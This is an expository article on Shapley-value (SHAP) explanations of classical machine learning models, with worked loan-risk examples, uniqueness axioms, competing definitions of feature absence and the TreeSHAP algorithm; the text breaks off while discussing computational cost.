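# Shapley-value explanations of classical machine learning models, and why large language models are harder to explain

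## Explaining one prediction with Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among those who took part. Machine learning researchers use it to explain a model's predictions. Suppose a bank's model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 65%, and would have put it at 20% with no information about the applicant. The rule divides the difference of 45 percentage points among the facts given to the model, such as the applicant's income and debt. These facts are called features, and the number of points assigned to each feature is its attribution. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is the best-known family of methods for computing these attributions, and also the name of the software library that implements them.

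### Models and their features

The simplest kind of model is a weighted sum. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Mx_M$$

In *Lecture I*, Covert and Lee (2022) describe a typical setting in which a bank wants to automate its credit decisions. The bank collects records of past applicants' age, income, job and savings, with a label for whether each applicant repaid. Training means finding the model weights that best reproduce the labels.

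A decision tree puts each applicant through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is below one threshold and then whether debt is above another, until the applicant reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A single tree is usually a crude predictor, so practitioners combine hundreds of them in an ensemble. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. A gradient-boosted ensemble adds trees one at a time, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums the outputs. Linear models, single trees and both kinds of ensemble are the classical models, and their features are usually the named columns of a table.

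A neural network has many layers, each of which computes weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function to the results before passing them to the next. A large language model is a neural network, often with billions of weights, that takes text as input. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the network returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is a model call, which means one evaluation of any model on one input.

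### One prediction and the whole model

A linear model is easy to explain because its weights describe how each feature relates to the prediction for every row of the table. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) points out that complex models have no such short summary, but that the relationships are easier to describe for a single prediction. An explanation of one prediction is called local, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all its inputs. The two can differ a good deal. For example, the age of an account might matter little across a bank's customers as a whole but determine the prediction for someone who opened an account last week.

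Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give a small example of a local explanation. Their naive Bayes classifier, trained on the passenger list of the Titanic, starts from a survival rate of 32% and predicts a 67% chance of survival for one passenger, an adult woman in third class. Her sex is the only feature that raises the figure. Her class lowers it, and her being an adult lowers it slightly. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent of one another given the outcome, so taking the logarithm turns its equation into a sum with one term per feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted an explanation of the same form for any model, including those whose equations are harder to split into separate terms.

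Local attributions can also help explain a model as a whole. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Shapley values*, take a gradient-boosted model of Boston house prices, calculate local values one row at a time, and combine them over many neighbourhoods to find the features with the largest average impact.

### The formula

Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how much the prediction changes can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", where the result is 1 if at least one input is 1. When either input is hidden, the other still guarantees a result of 1, so each input scores zero even though together they determine the result.

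The Shapley value avoids this by measuring each feature's effect when it is added to every possible subset of the other features. A coalition is a set of features treated as present while the rest are treated as absent. The value function, $v(S)$, gives the model's output for each coalition $S$. Most models cannot run with empty columns, so the value function needs a rule for filling in the absent features, and different rules lead to different explanations. The attributions start from a baseline, $v(\varnothing)$, which is the output with every feature absent.

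For a model with $M$ features, which together form the set $F$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that does not contain feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The term in square brackets is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in the output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front weights that change.

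The weight is the probability that feature $i$ joins exactly the coalition $S$ when the features arrive one at a time in random order. There are $M!$ possible orders (for three features, $3 \times 2 \times 1 = 6$). For $i$ to join $S$, the members of $S$ must arrive first, in any of $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining features must arrive after $i$, in any of $(M-|S|-1)!$ orders. Multiplying these two numbers and dividing by $M!$ gives the weight. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it in the same terms, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

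A feature is equally likely to arrive in any position, so each coalition size has the same total weight, $1/M$, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. With three features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3, each of the two one-member coalitions has 1/6, and the coalition of both other features has 1/3. With eleven features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/11, and each of the 252 coalitions of five has 1/2,772.

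### A loan application worked through

Take an invented applicant and a credit model with three features: income, debt and the age of the applicant's bank account. The value function gives these predicted risks of default:

| Features present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 20% |
| Income | 30% |
| Debt | 35% |
| Account age | 20% |
| Income and debt | 60% |
| Income and account age | 30% |
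| Debt and account age | 40% |
| All three | 65% |

Income can join four coalitions. It adds 10 points to the empty coalition (from 20% to 30%), 25 points to debt alone (35% to 60%), 10 points to account age alone (20% to 30%) and 25 points to debt and account age together (40% to 65%). With the weights for three features, its Shapley value is

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(25) + \tfrac{1}{6}(10) + \tfrac{1}{3}(25) = 17.5$$

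The same calculation for debt is $\tfrac{1}{3}(15) + \tfrac{1}{6}(30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(35) = 25$. For account age it is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(5) = 2.5$. A list of all six orders of arrival, with the points that each feature adds when its turn comes, leads to the same averages:

| Order of arrival | Income | Debt | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|
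| Income, debt, account age | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Income, account age, debt | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Debt, income, account age | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Debt, account age, income | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Account age, income, debt | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Account age, debt, income | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **17.5** | **25** | **2.5** |

Every row adds up to 45 percentage points, the difference between the baseline of 20% and the prediction of 65%, so the averages do too. Debt contributes more than half of this applicant's extra risk, and the age of the account contributes very little.

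### Interaction

Income alone raises the predicted risk by 10 points, and debt alone raises it by 15. Together they raise it by 40 points, which is 15 more than the 25 their separate effects add up to. The extra 15 points are an interaction, which is the part of several features' combined effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. A plausible reason for this one is that a large debt is more dangerous to someone who earns little.

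Štrumbelj and Kononenko build their method on this idea. They define the interaction of any group of features as the group's total effect minus the interactions of all the smaller groups inside it. In the loan example, this gives 10 points to income alone, 15 to debt alone, 15 to the pair of income and debt, and 5 to the pair of debt and account age. The other three groups, including account age alone, get zero. They then divide each interaction equally among its members, because it would not exist without all of them. Income receives its own 10 points and half of 15, which makes 17.5. Debt receives its own 15, plus 7.5 from the pair with income and 2.5 from the pair with account age, which makes 25. Account age receives 2.5. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that this division always agrees with the Shapley formula.

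Interactions can also be negative, as in "1 OR 1". When both inputs are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expression has a 3/4 chance of being true. Learning that either input is 1 raises the chance to 1, a gain of 1/4, and learning the other then adds nothing. The two separate effects of 1/4 add up to 1/4 more than the joint effect, so the interaction is −1/4. Each input's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half the interaction, or 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, so the two no longer count as irrelevant.

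If features do not interact, each one adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so the order of arrival makes no difference. This is true of a linear model whose features are independent. It is generally not true of trees. For example, if a tree tests debt only for applicants with low incomes, the effect of one feature depends on the other. The Shapley value is still a single number per feature, so income's 17.5 points do not separate out the 7.5 that depend on debt.

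### Four properties and a uniqueness theorem

Halving an interaction is one way to divide it, but others are possible. The argument for the Shapley value is that it satisfies four properties that game theorists regard as requirements of a fair division, and each has a plain meaning for a prediction.

Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the model's output with all features present minus the baseline. In the loan example, they must add up to 45 points. Štrumbelj and Kononenko note that this puts attributions on a common scale, which makes them easier to compare across predictions and models.

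By symmetry, two features receive equal attributions if they make the same difference when added to any coalition that contains neither. The order and names of the table's columns cannot affect the attributions.

Under the null player property, a feature that never changes the output gets a Shapley value of zero. Account age in the loan example is nearly such a feature, because it changes the output only when debt is also present. That change is 5 points, so account age gets a nonzero value.

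Additivity applies when two value functions are added together. If a bank scores applicants by adding the outputs of two models, each feature's attribution for the total must equal the sum of its attributions for the two models. Covert and Lee state a slightly stronger version, linearity, which also covers multiplication by a constant. If a forest averages the outputs of its trees, then by linearity each feature's attribution for the forest is the average of its attributions for the trees.

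Shapley proved in 1953 that the formula above is the only rule with all four properties. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives his original list, which had only three axioms because his version of efficiency already covered players who contribute nothing. Interactions help show why the theorem holds. Any value function, measured from its baseline, is a sum of simple functions, each equal to one interaction when every feature in a particular group is present and zero otherwise. In each simple function, features outside the group are null players and get zero. Features inside the group are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total. Additivity then requires adding each feature's shares across the simple functions, so only one result is possible.

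Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms need to apply only to games built from the game at hand and its subgames, which are the same game played by fewer players. A user with only one prediction to explain can therefore rely on the theorem without needing a rule that works for every possible value function.

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a matter of fairness. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) shows that efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity determine the Shapley value uniquely, without additivity. Strong monotonicity means that if the bank retrains its model and debt now adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the attribution for debt cannot fall.

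Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Young's result to machine learning and renamed its conditions. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency and consistency to strong monotonicity. A third condition, missingness, gives zero to features that are missing from the original input. They left out symmetry, claiming that consistency implies it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that it does not. His counterexample is a rule that always uses one fixed order of arrival instead of averaging over orders. Suppose the output is 0 with no features, 1 with either of two features and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, yet the rule gives one of them 2 and the other 1. It satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, so symmetry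 must be required separately. Van Batenburg also found that the formula printed in Lundberg and Lee's theorem does not always add up to the prediction. The version above follows another equation in their paper, which does.

Even a correct uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the output only after a value function has been chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which still states the theorem without the symmetry axiom, notes that this choice remains open and affects the result. The axioms also don't establish whether a division that satisfies them is a good explanation.

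### From game theory to machine learning

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 for games whose players were people or firms, where the value function gave the worth that each group could achieve by cooperating. According to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008), the rule became a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications to economic and political models. Statisticians later used it in regression to divide credit among overlapping variables. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, that approach trains a separate model for every subset of the features.

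Štrumbelj and Kononenko's first version, from 2009, also relied on retraining. In their 2010 paper, they instead used a single trained classifier and averaged its predictions over possible values of the absent features, with a sampling method to keep the calculation manageable. In 2014 they presented a method for both classifiers and regression models. Their experiment with 122 participants suggested that the explanations improved people's understanding of a model.

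Lundberg and Lee brought the idea to a wide audience in a 2017 paper. They showed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a baseline plus one number per feature, even though some were designed for neural networks and had no stated link to game theory. They argued that only Shapley values have the desirable properties among explanations of this form, and they proposed SHAP as the common standard that the other methods approximate. They also offered faster ways to estimate the values. According to van Batenburg, the paper had more than 29,000 citations by October 2025.

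### The number of coalitions

The need for faster methods follows directly from the formula. Each feature is either present or absent, so every additional feature doubles the number of coalitions. One feature gives two coalitions, two give four, and three give the eight rows of the loan table. A model with $M$ features has $2^M$, and the exact formula uses the value of every one of them:

| Features | Coalitions |
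|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

Covert and Lee consider the direct calculation intractable beyond about 20 features. Explaining a credit model's decision on one applicant would require more than a billion values of $v$ with only 30 features.

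## What it means to leave a feature out

The loan table's 30% risk for income alone depends on the rule for filling in debt and account age. Researchers mainly use four rules. In the formulas below, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the row to explain, $x_S$ holds that row's values for the features in coalition $S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features.

### Four definitions of absence

The simplest rule takes every absent value from a fixed baseline, which is a single reference row $z$:

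$$v(S) = f(x_S, z_{\bar S})$$

The attributions then add up to $f(x) - f(z)$, the difference between two predictions. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, say that this suits contrastive questions, such as why a model gives person A a higher risk of stroke than person B. The choice of $z$ can also reflect what the reader needs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the reference row has the applicant's own age, which cannot be changed, age never varies in the calculation and receives an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that in other situations no reference row is clearly better than another.

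The interventional definition averages over many rows instead of relying on one:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $X$ is a row drawn at random from the population. In practice, the software takes $n$ rows of background data, overwrites the columns in $S$ with the applicant's values, and averages the model's predictions. The absent features keep their correlations with one another, because their values come from the same row, but they lose any correlation with the features that are present. For example, a row can combine a high earner's income with the debts of someone who earns very little. Many papers call Shapley values computed this way marginal Shapley values.

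The conditional definition averages only over rows that agree with what is known:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

If income is present, the average covers only people with that income, so debt takes values that are plausible for them. But very few rows may match. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each of the applicant's values is unique in the data, every coalition except the empty one matches only the applicant's own row. Then $v(S) = f(x)$ for all of those coalitions, and every feature gets the same attribution regardless of what the model does. In their table of 442 diabetes patients, adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to cause this.

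Analysts therefore have to estimate the conditional distribution. Covert and Lee list several methods, such as assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution or training a second model to generate the missing values. They warn that none is guaranteed to approximate the distribution perfectly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using neural networks already trained on many other tables. If the features are independent, the known values carry no information about the absent ones, so the conditional and interventional definitions give the same result.

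The path-dependent definition works only for trees. It relies on a record of how many training rows reached each test in the tree. Where a test uses a present feature, the calculation follows the applicant's branch. Where the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. For a tree whose leaves $\ell$ hold the values $c_\ell$,

$$v(S) = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \prod_{t \,\in\, \text{path to } \ell} q_t(S)$$

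The product runs over the tests on the path to leaf $\ell$. For a present feature, $q_t(S)$ is 1 if the applicant takes the branch towards $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. For an absent feature, it is the share of training rows reaching that test that took the branch. The tree already stores these counts, so this method needs no background data.

### Two identical features

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model has two features and outputs the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 1 or −1 equally often, so their mean is 0. The row to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same example with values of 0 and 1.

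| Features present | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where $x_2$ is present alone. Under the interventional definition, $x_1$ still varies as it does in the whole population, so the average output is 0. Under the conditional definition, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ means that $x_1 = 1$ too, so the output is 1. With two features there are two orders of arrival, each with a weight of ½:

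$$\text{Interventional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

$$\text{Conditional:}\quad \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5$$

A fixed baseline of $(0, 0)$ also gives 1 and 0, as does the path-dependent rule for a tree that tests only $x_1$.

The interventional values show which inputs the model's calculation depends on. Changing $x_2$ doesn't affect the output, so $x_2$ gets no credit. The conditional values show how much knowing each feature helps someone predict the output. Knowing either feature is enough to predict the output exactly, so the two share the credit. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) calls the interventional values "true to the model" and the conditional values "true to the data".

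Both pairs of numbers are Shapley values, and each satisfies all four axioms for its own value function. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, because so many versions exist, the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer any one of them. They prove a separate uniqueness theorem for the fixed-baseline version, with axioms that apply to the model itself. One of the extra axioms requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave the attributions unchanged. The user still has to choose the baseline.

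### Interventional or conditional

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula. Because that formula is hard to compute, they assumed the features were independent and approximated it with the interventional formula. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional formula is the right definition, and that researchers who looked for better estimates of the conditional formula were making SHAP worse.

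Their argument is about causes. People with high incomes tend to have more savings, so observing a high income is evidence of high savings. But typing a higher income into the bank's software leaves the savings column as it was. Janzing and colleagues separate the inputs of the program from the real-world facts that those inputs record, and consider what happens to the output when someone sets some of the inputs by hand. They use the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that someone has set, as opposed to one that someone has merely observed:

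$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional formula. The only causal knowledge it requires is that the program's inputs determine its output.

In the example of the identical features, the conditional method can credit $x_2$, which the model ignores, without violating the null player property. The property applies to the value function, and the conditional value function changes when $x_2$ joins the empty coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that this could mislead fairness reviewers who require a model to ignore a certain feature. A large conditional attribution could make them think the model uses the feature when it does not. Their linear model of diabetes used only three of its ten features, yet the conditional method gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

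Janzing and colleagues also ran a numerical comparison on linear models, taking a feature's weight times its distance from the mean as the correct attribution. The interventional values came closer to this standard on both simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. This is weak evidence, because for a linear model the standard is itself the interventional Shapley value.

Supporters of the conditional definition object that the interventional calculation runs the model on impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where mixing the columns of two people can produce a "husband" who has "never married". The training data contain no such person, so training did not constrain the model's output for one, and that output can make the explanation misleading. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for computing conditional values,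 argues that outputs for such inputs have little practical relevance.

The conditional definition also has a statistical justification. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that a conditional average minimises the squared error, so it is the natural best guess of the model's output when some features are unknown. Covert and Lee suggest that the conditional definition may also be closer to human reasoning, since people who lack a fact usually infer plausible values from the facts they have.

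Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, favour the interventional definition but distinguish two uses. A model's behaviour on inputs unlike the training data can be worth knowing if the aim is to understand the model itself. Using interventional values to learn about the world requires further assumptions, because the data contain no evidence about combinations that never occur.

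The choice between the two definitions should therefore depend on the purpose of the explanation. In the United States, as Filom and colleagues point out, lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. A conditional explanation could name a column that the model never used, so the interventional definition suits this purpose better, as long as the model behaves sensibly on the mixed rows. Conditional values are more useful to a medical researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a predicted disease. The field has no agreed default. In 2019 Frye and colleagues called the interventional calculation standard, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional one standard.

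### Using a known causal graph

Neither definition accounts for what causes what in the world. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, and the season affects the temperature. The interventional values give the season no credit if the model does not use it directly. The conditional values give it some credit because it is correlated with the temperature, but they would do the same if the correlation had some other cause.

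*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same expression as Janzing and colleagues, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but applies the intervention to the world instead of the program's inputs. Setting the season to winter then lowers the temperature, but setting the temperature doesn't change the season. The method requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It can also split each attribution into a direct effect on the output and an indirect effect through other features.

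Frye and colleagues keep the conditional value function and change the orders of arrival. If $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of features that arrive before $i$ in order $\pi$, the asymmetric Shapley value is

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\bigr]$$

The weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1, and equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To favour root causes, an analyst gives weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects. Giving weight only to orders in which effects come first favours immediate causes. The resulting values still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player property, but not symmetry. Frye and colleagues consider the loss of symmetry an advantage when one feature completely determines another, because the analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause.

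In the example of the identical features, the answers depend on why $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Each cell gives the attributions for $x_1$ and then $x_2$, and the asymmetric values favour root causes:

| Reason for the correlation | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
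| A hidden third factor causes both | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the last row, the asymmetric method gives $x_2$ half the credit, even though changing $x_2$ would affect neither $x_1$ nor the output. This is Heskes and colleagues' main objection to the method.

They also show that asymmetric values can change abruptly. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is true. Each feature gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If an analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, although the data and the model have not changed.

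Both teams tried their methods on real data. Heskes and colleagues compared two days in Washington, D.C., one in October and one in December. Both days were about 13°C, which is low for October and high for December, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, based almost entirely on temperature. The asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and the causal values credited both season and temperature.

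Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then placed age, sex, native country and race before all the other features. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary conditional value but the largest asymmetric value, because it helps predict later features such as marital status, occupation and working hours. Its large asymmetric value doesn't mean the network relied heavily on the sex column itself.

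Analysts rarely know the full causal graph. Frye and colleagues' method requires only a partial order, such as age coming before education. Heskes and colleagues' method also requires knowing whether correlated features at the same stage influence each other or share a hidden cause. If these assumptions are wrong, the attributions can be wrong too, and analysts can't detect the error from the model's predictions.

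### Two trees with the same function

The path-dependent definition has a separate problem, which is that its values depend on how a tree arranges its tests. Imagine a model that outputs 1 for applicants who have both a steady job and savings, and 0 for everyone else. Of 100 applicants in the training data, 40 have both, 10 have only a job, 10 have only savings and 40 have neither. One tree tests for the job first and then, among those with a job, for savings. Another tests for savings first. The two trees give the same output for every possible applicant. For someone with both a job and savings, the calculations are:

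| | Path-dependent, job first | Path-dependent, savings first | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$(neither) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $v$(job) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $v$(savings) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $v$(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution for job** | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Attribution for savings** | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the job-first tree, only people with jobs reach the savings test, and 40 of those 50 pass it. When the job is present and savings are absent, the rule therefore gives 0.8, the same as the conditional definition. When savings are present and the job is absent, the rule uses the counts at the top of the tree, where 50 of all 100 applicants have a job. It does not account for people with savings being more likely to have a job, so it gives 0.5, the same as the interventional definition. The job gets three times as much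 credit as savings in this tree and a third as much in the other.

Filom and colleagues constructed a similar pair of trees that fitted the data almost equally well at each split, and found that the top-ranked feature differed for a substantial part of the data. Liu and colleagues proved that more data does not solve the problem, because when features are correlated, the path-dependent values can converge to different numbers from the interventional ones.

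The rule was introduced as a way to compute conditional averages. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) made it the default in TreeExplainer, its method for explaining tree models, with an option to treat features as independent. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that the algorithm does not always return the correct conditional values, which are hard to compute in general. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, Lundberg explained by email that the method assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

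The definition in use can depend on the software and its defaults. Liu and colleagues report that XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for gradient-boosted trees, use the path-dependent version. According to Laberge and Pequignot, the SHAP library uses the interventional version by default when given a reference dataset. Two analysts can therefore get different attributions for the same prediction from the same model if only one of them supplies a reference dataset.

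## Exact Shapley values for linear models and tree ensembles

With 30 features, the Shapley formula uses the values of more than a billion coalitions. For linear models and most tree ensembles, however, these values are so closely related that a much shorter calculation gives the same answer. Apart from rounding, this answer is exact for whichever definition of an absent feature the calculation uses.

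### Linear models

A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Under the interventional definition, the value function is therefore

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j]$$

When feature $i$ joins a coalition, $w_i x_i$ replaces $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, and the Shapley weights add up to 1, so

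$$\phi_i = w_i\,\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr)$$

In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. Suppose a model predicts the risk of default, in percent, as 30 minus 0.4 times income plus 0.5 times debt, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. The average applicant earns 50 and owes 20, which gives a baseline of 20%. An applicant who earns 30 and owes 40 has a predicted risk of 38%. Income contributes $-0.4 \times (30 - 50) = 8$ points and debt contributes $0.5 \times (40 - 20) = 10$, which add up to the 18-point difference from the baseline.

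This derivation uses only the mean of each column, so correlations between features do not affect the Shapley values. Correlations do affect them under the conditional definition, because knowing an applicant's income changes the applicant's expected debt.

Logistic regression passes a weighted sum, known as the log-odds, through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. The formula above is exact for the log-odds but not for the probability, because a feature's effect on the probability depends on where the other features' values put the sum on the curve.

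### Splitting a tree into leaves

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for trees under the path-dependent definition. Because Shapley values are additive, the algorithm can explain each tree of an ensemble separately and add up the attributions.

The same argument applies within a single tree. The tree's output is a sum of functions, one per leaf, each equal to the leaf's value for rows that reach that leaf and zero for all others. A method for computing the Shapley values of one leaf's function is therefore enough.

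Take an invented tree with three tests, grown on 100 past applicants:

| Leaf | Path | Training applicants | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low debt | 60 | 10% |
| B | High debt, high income | 20 | 20% |
| C | High debt, low income, old account | 15 | 40% |
| D | High debt, low income, new account | 5 | 80% |

The baseline is the average prediction over the training applicants, $0.6 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 20 + 0.15 \times 40 + 0.05 \times 80 = 20\%$. An applicant with high debt, a low income and a new account reaches leaf D, so the attributions must add up to $80 - 20 = 60$ points.

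Each feature on the path to a leaf supplies one of two factors. If feature $j$ is present, the factor $o_j$ is 1 when the applicant's value leads towards the leaf and 0 when it leads away. If the feature is absent, the factor $z_j$ is the share of training applicants who went towards the leaf at that test. A leaf with the value $c$ then adds

$$c \prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j$$

to $v(S)$, where both products cover only the features on its path. On the path to leaf D, the shares are 0.4 for debt, 0.5 for income and 0.25 for account age. With only debt present, the leaf adds $80 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 10$ points.

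Features that the path does not test are null players for that leaf, so they get zero credit from it. Leaf A involves only debt, so it has two coalitions, and leaf D has eight, even if the bank's table has hundreds of other columns.

### Counting coalitions by size

A deep path still has too many coalitions to list. TreeSHAP avoids listing them because the Shapley weight of a coalition depends only on its size. When feature $i$ joins $S$, the leaf's output changes by $c\,(o_i - z_i)$ times the product of the other features' factors. The algorithm needs only the total of these products for each coalition size, and it can find the totals by multiplying out

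$$\prod_{j \neq i} (z_j + o_j\,y)$$

Here $y$ is a bookkeeping symbol whose power counts the features present. For account age at leaf D, the other features are debt and income, and the product is

$$(0.4 + y)(0.5 + y) = 0.2 + 0.9y + y^2$$

The 0.2 belongs to the empty coalition. The 0.9 is the total for debt alone (0.5) and income alone (0.4), and the final 1 belongs to the two together. With the weights for three features, the sum is $\tfrac13(0.2) + \tfrac16(0.9) + \tfrac13(1) = 0.55$. Leaf D therefore gives account age $80 \times (1 - 0.25) \times 0.55 = 33$ points. The same calculation for every leaf and feature gives:

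| Leaf | Debt | Income | Account age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| B | 3 | −7 | 0 | −4 |
| C | 6 | 4.5 | −16.5 | −6 |
| D | 24 | 19 | 33 | 76 |
| **Whole tree** | **27** | **16.5** | **16.5** | **60** |

The negative numbers come from leaves that this applicant does not reach. For example, leaf A contributes 6 points to the baseline, and those points disappear once the applicant's high debt is known.

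TreeSHAP saves further work by sharing calculations between leaves. It walks down from the top of the tree with a list of totals, one for each coalition size. The list is 0.4 and 1 after the debt test, 0.2, 0.9 and 1 after the income test, and 0.05, 0.425, 1.15 and 1 after the account test. At the leaf, the algorithm removes one feature at a time by reversing its multiplication, which leaves the totals for the other features. If a path tests the same feature twice, the algorithm replaces the feature's earlier entry with an updated one. Lundberg and colleagues' version works on the same principle but also builds the Shapley weights into the list as it grows.

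### From exponential to polynomial cost

The notation $O(D^2)$ means that the number of steps in an algorithm grows no faster than the square of $D$, ignoring constant factors. Suppose an ensemble has $T$ trees of depth $D$, with up to $L$ leaves each, and uses $M$ features. A direct calculation runs through all $2^M$ coalitions and may visit every leaf for each one, which takes $O(TL2^M)$ steps. A program that repeats this work separately for every feature takes $O(TLM2^M)$ steps.

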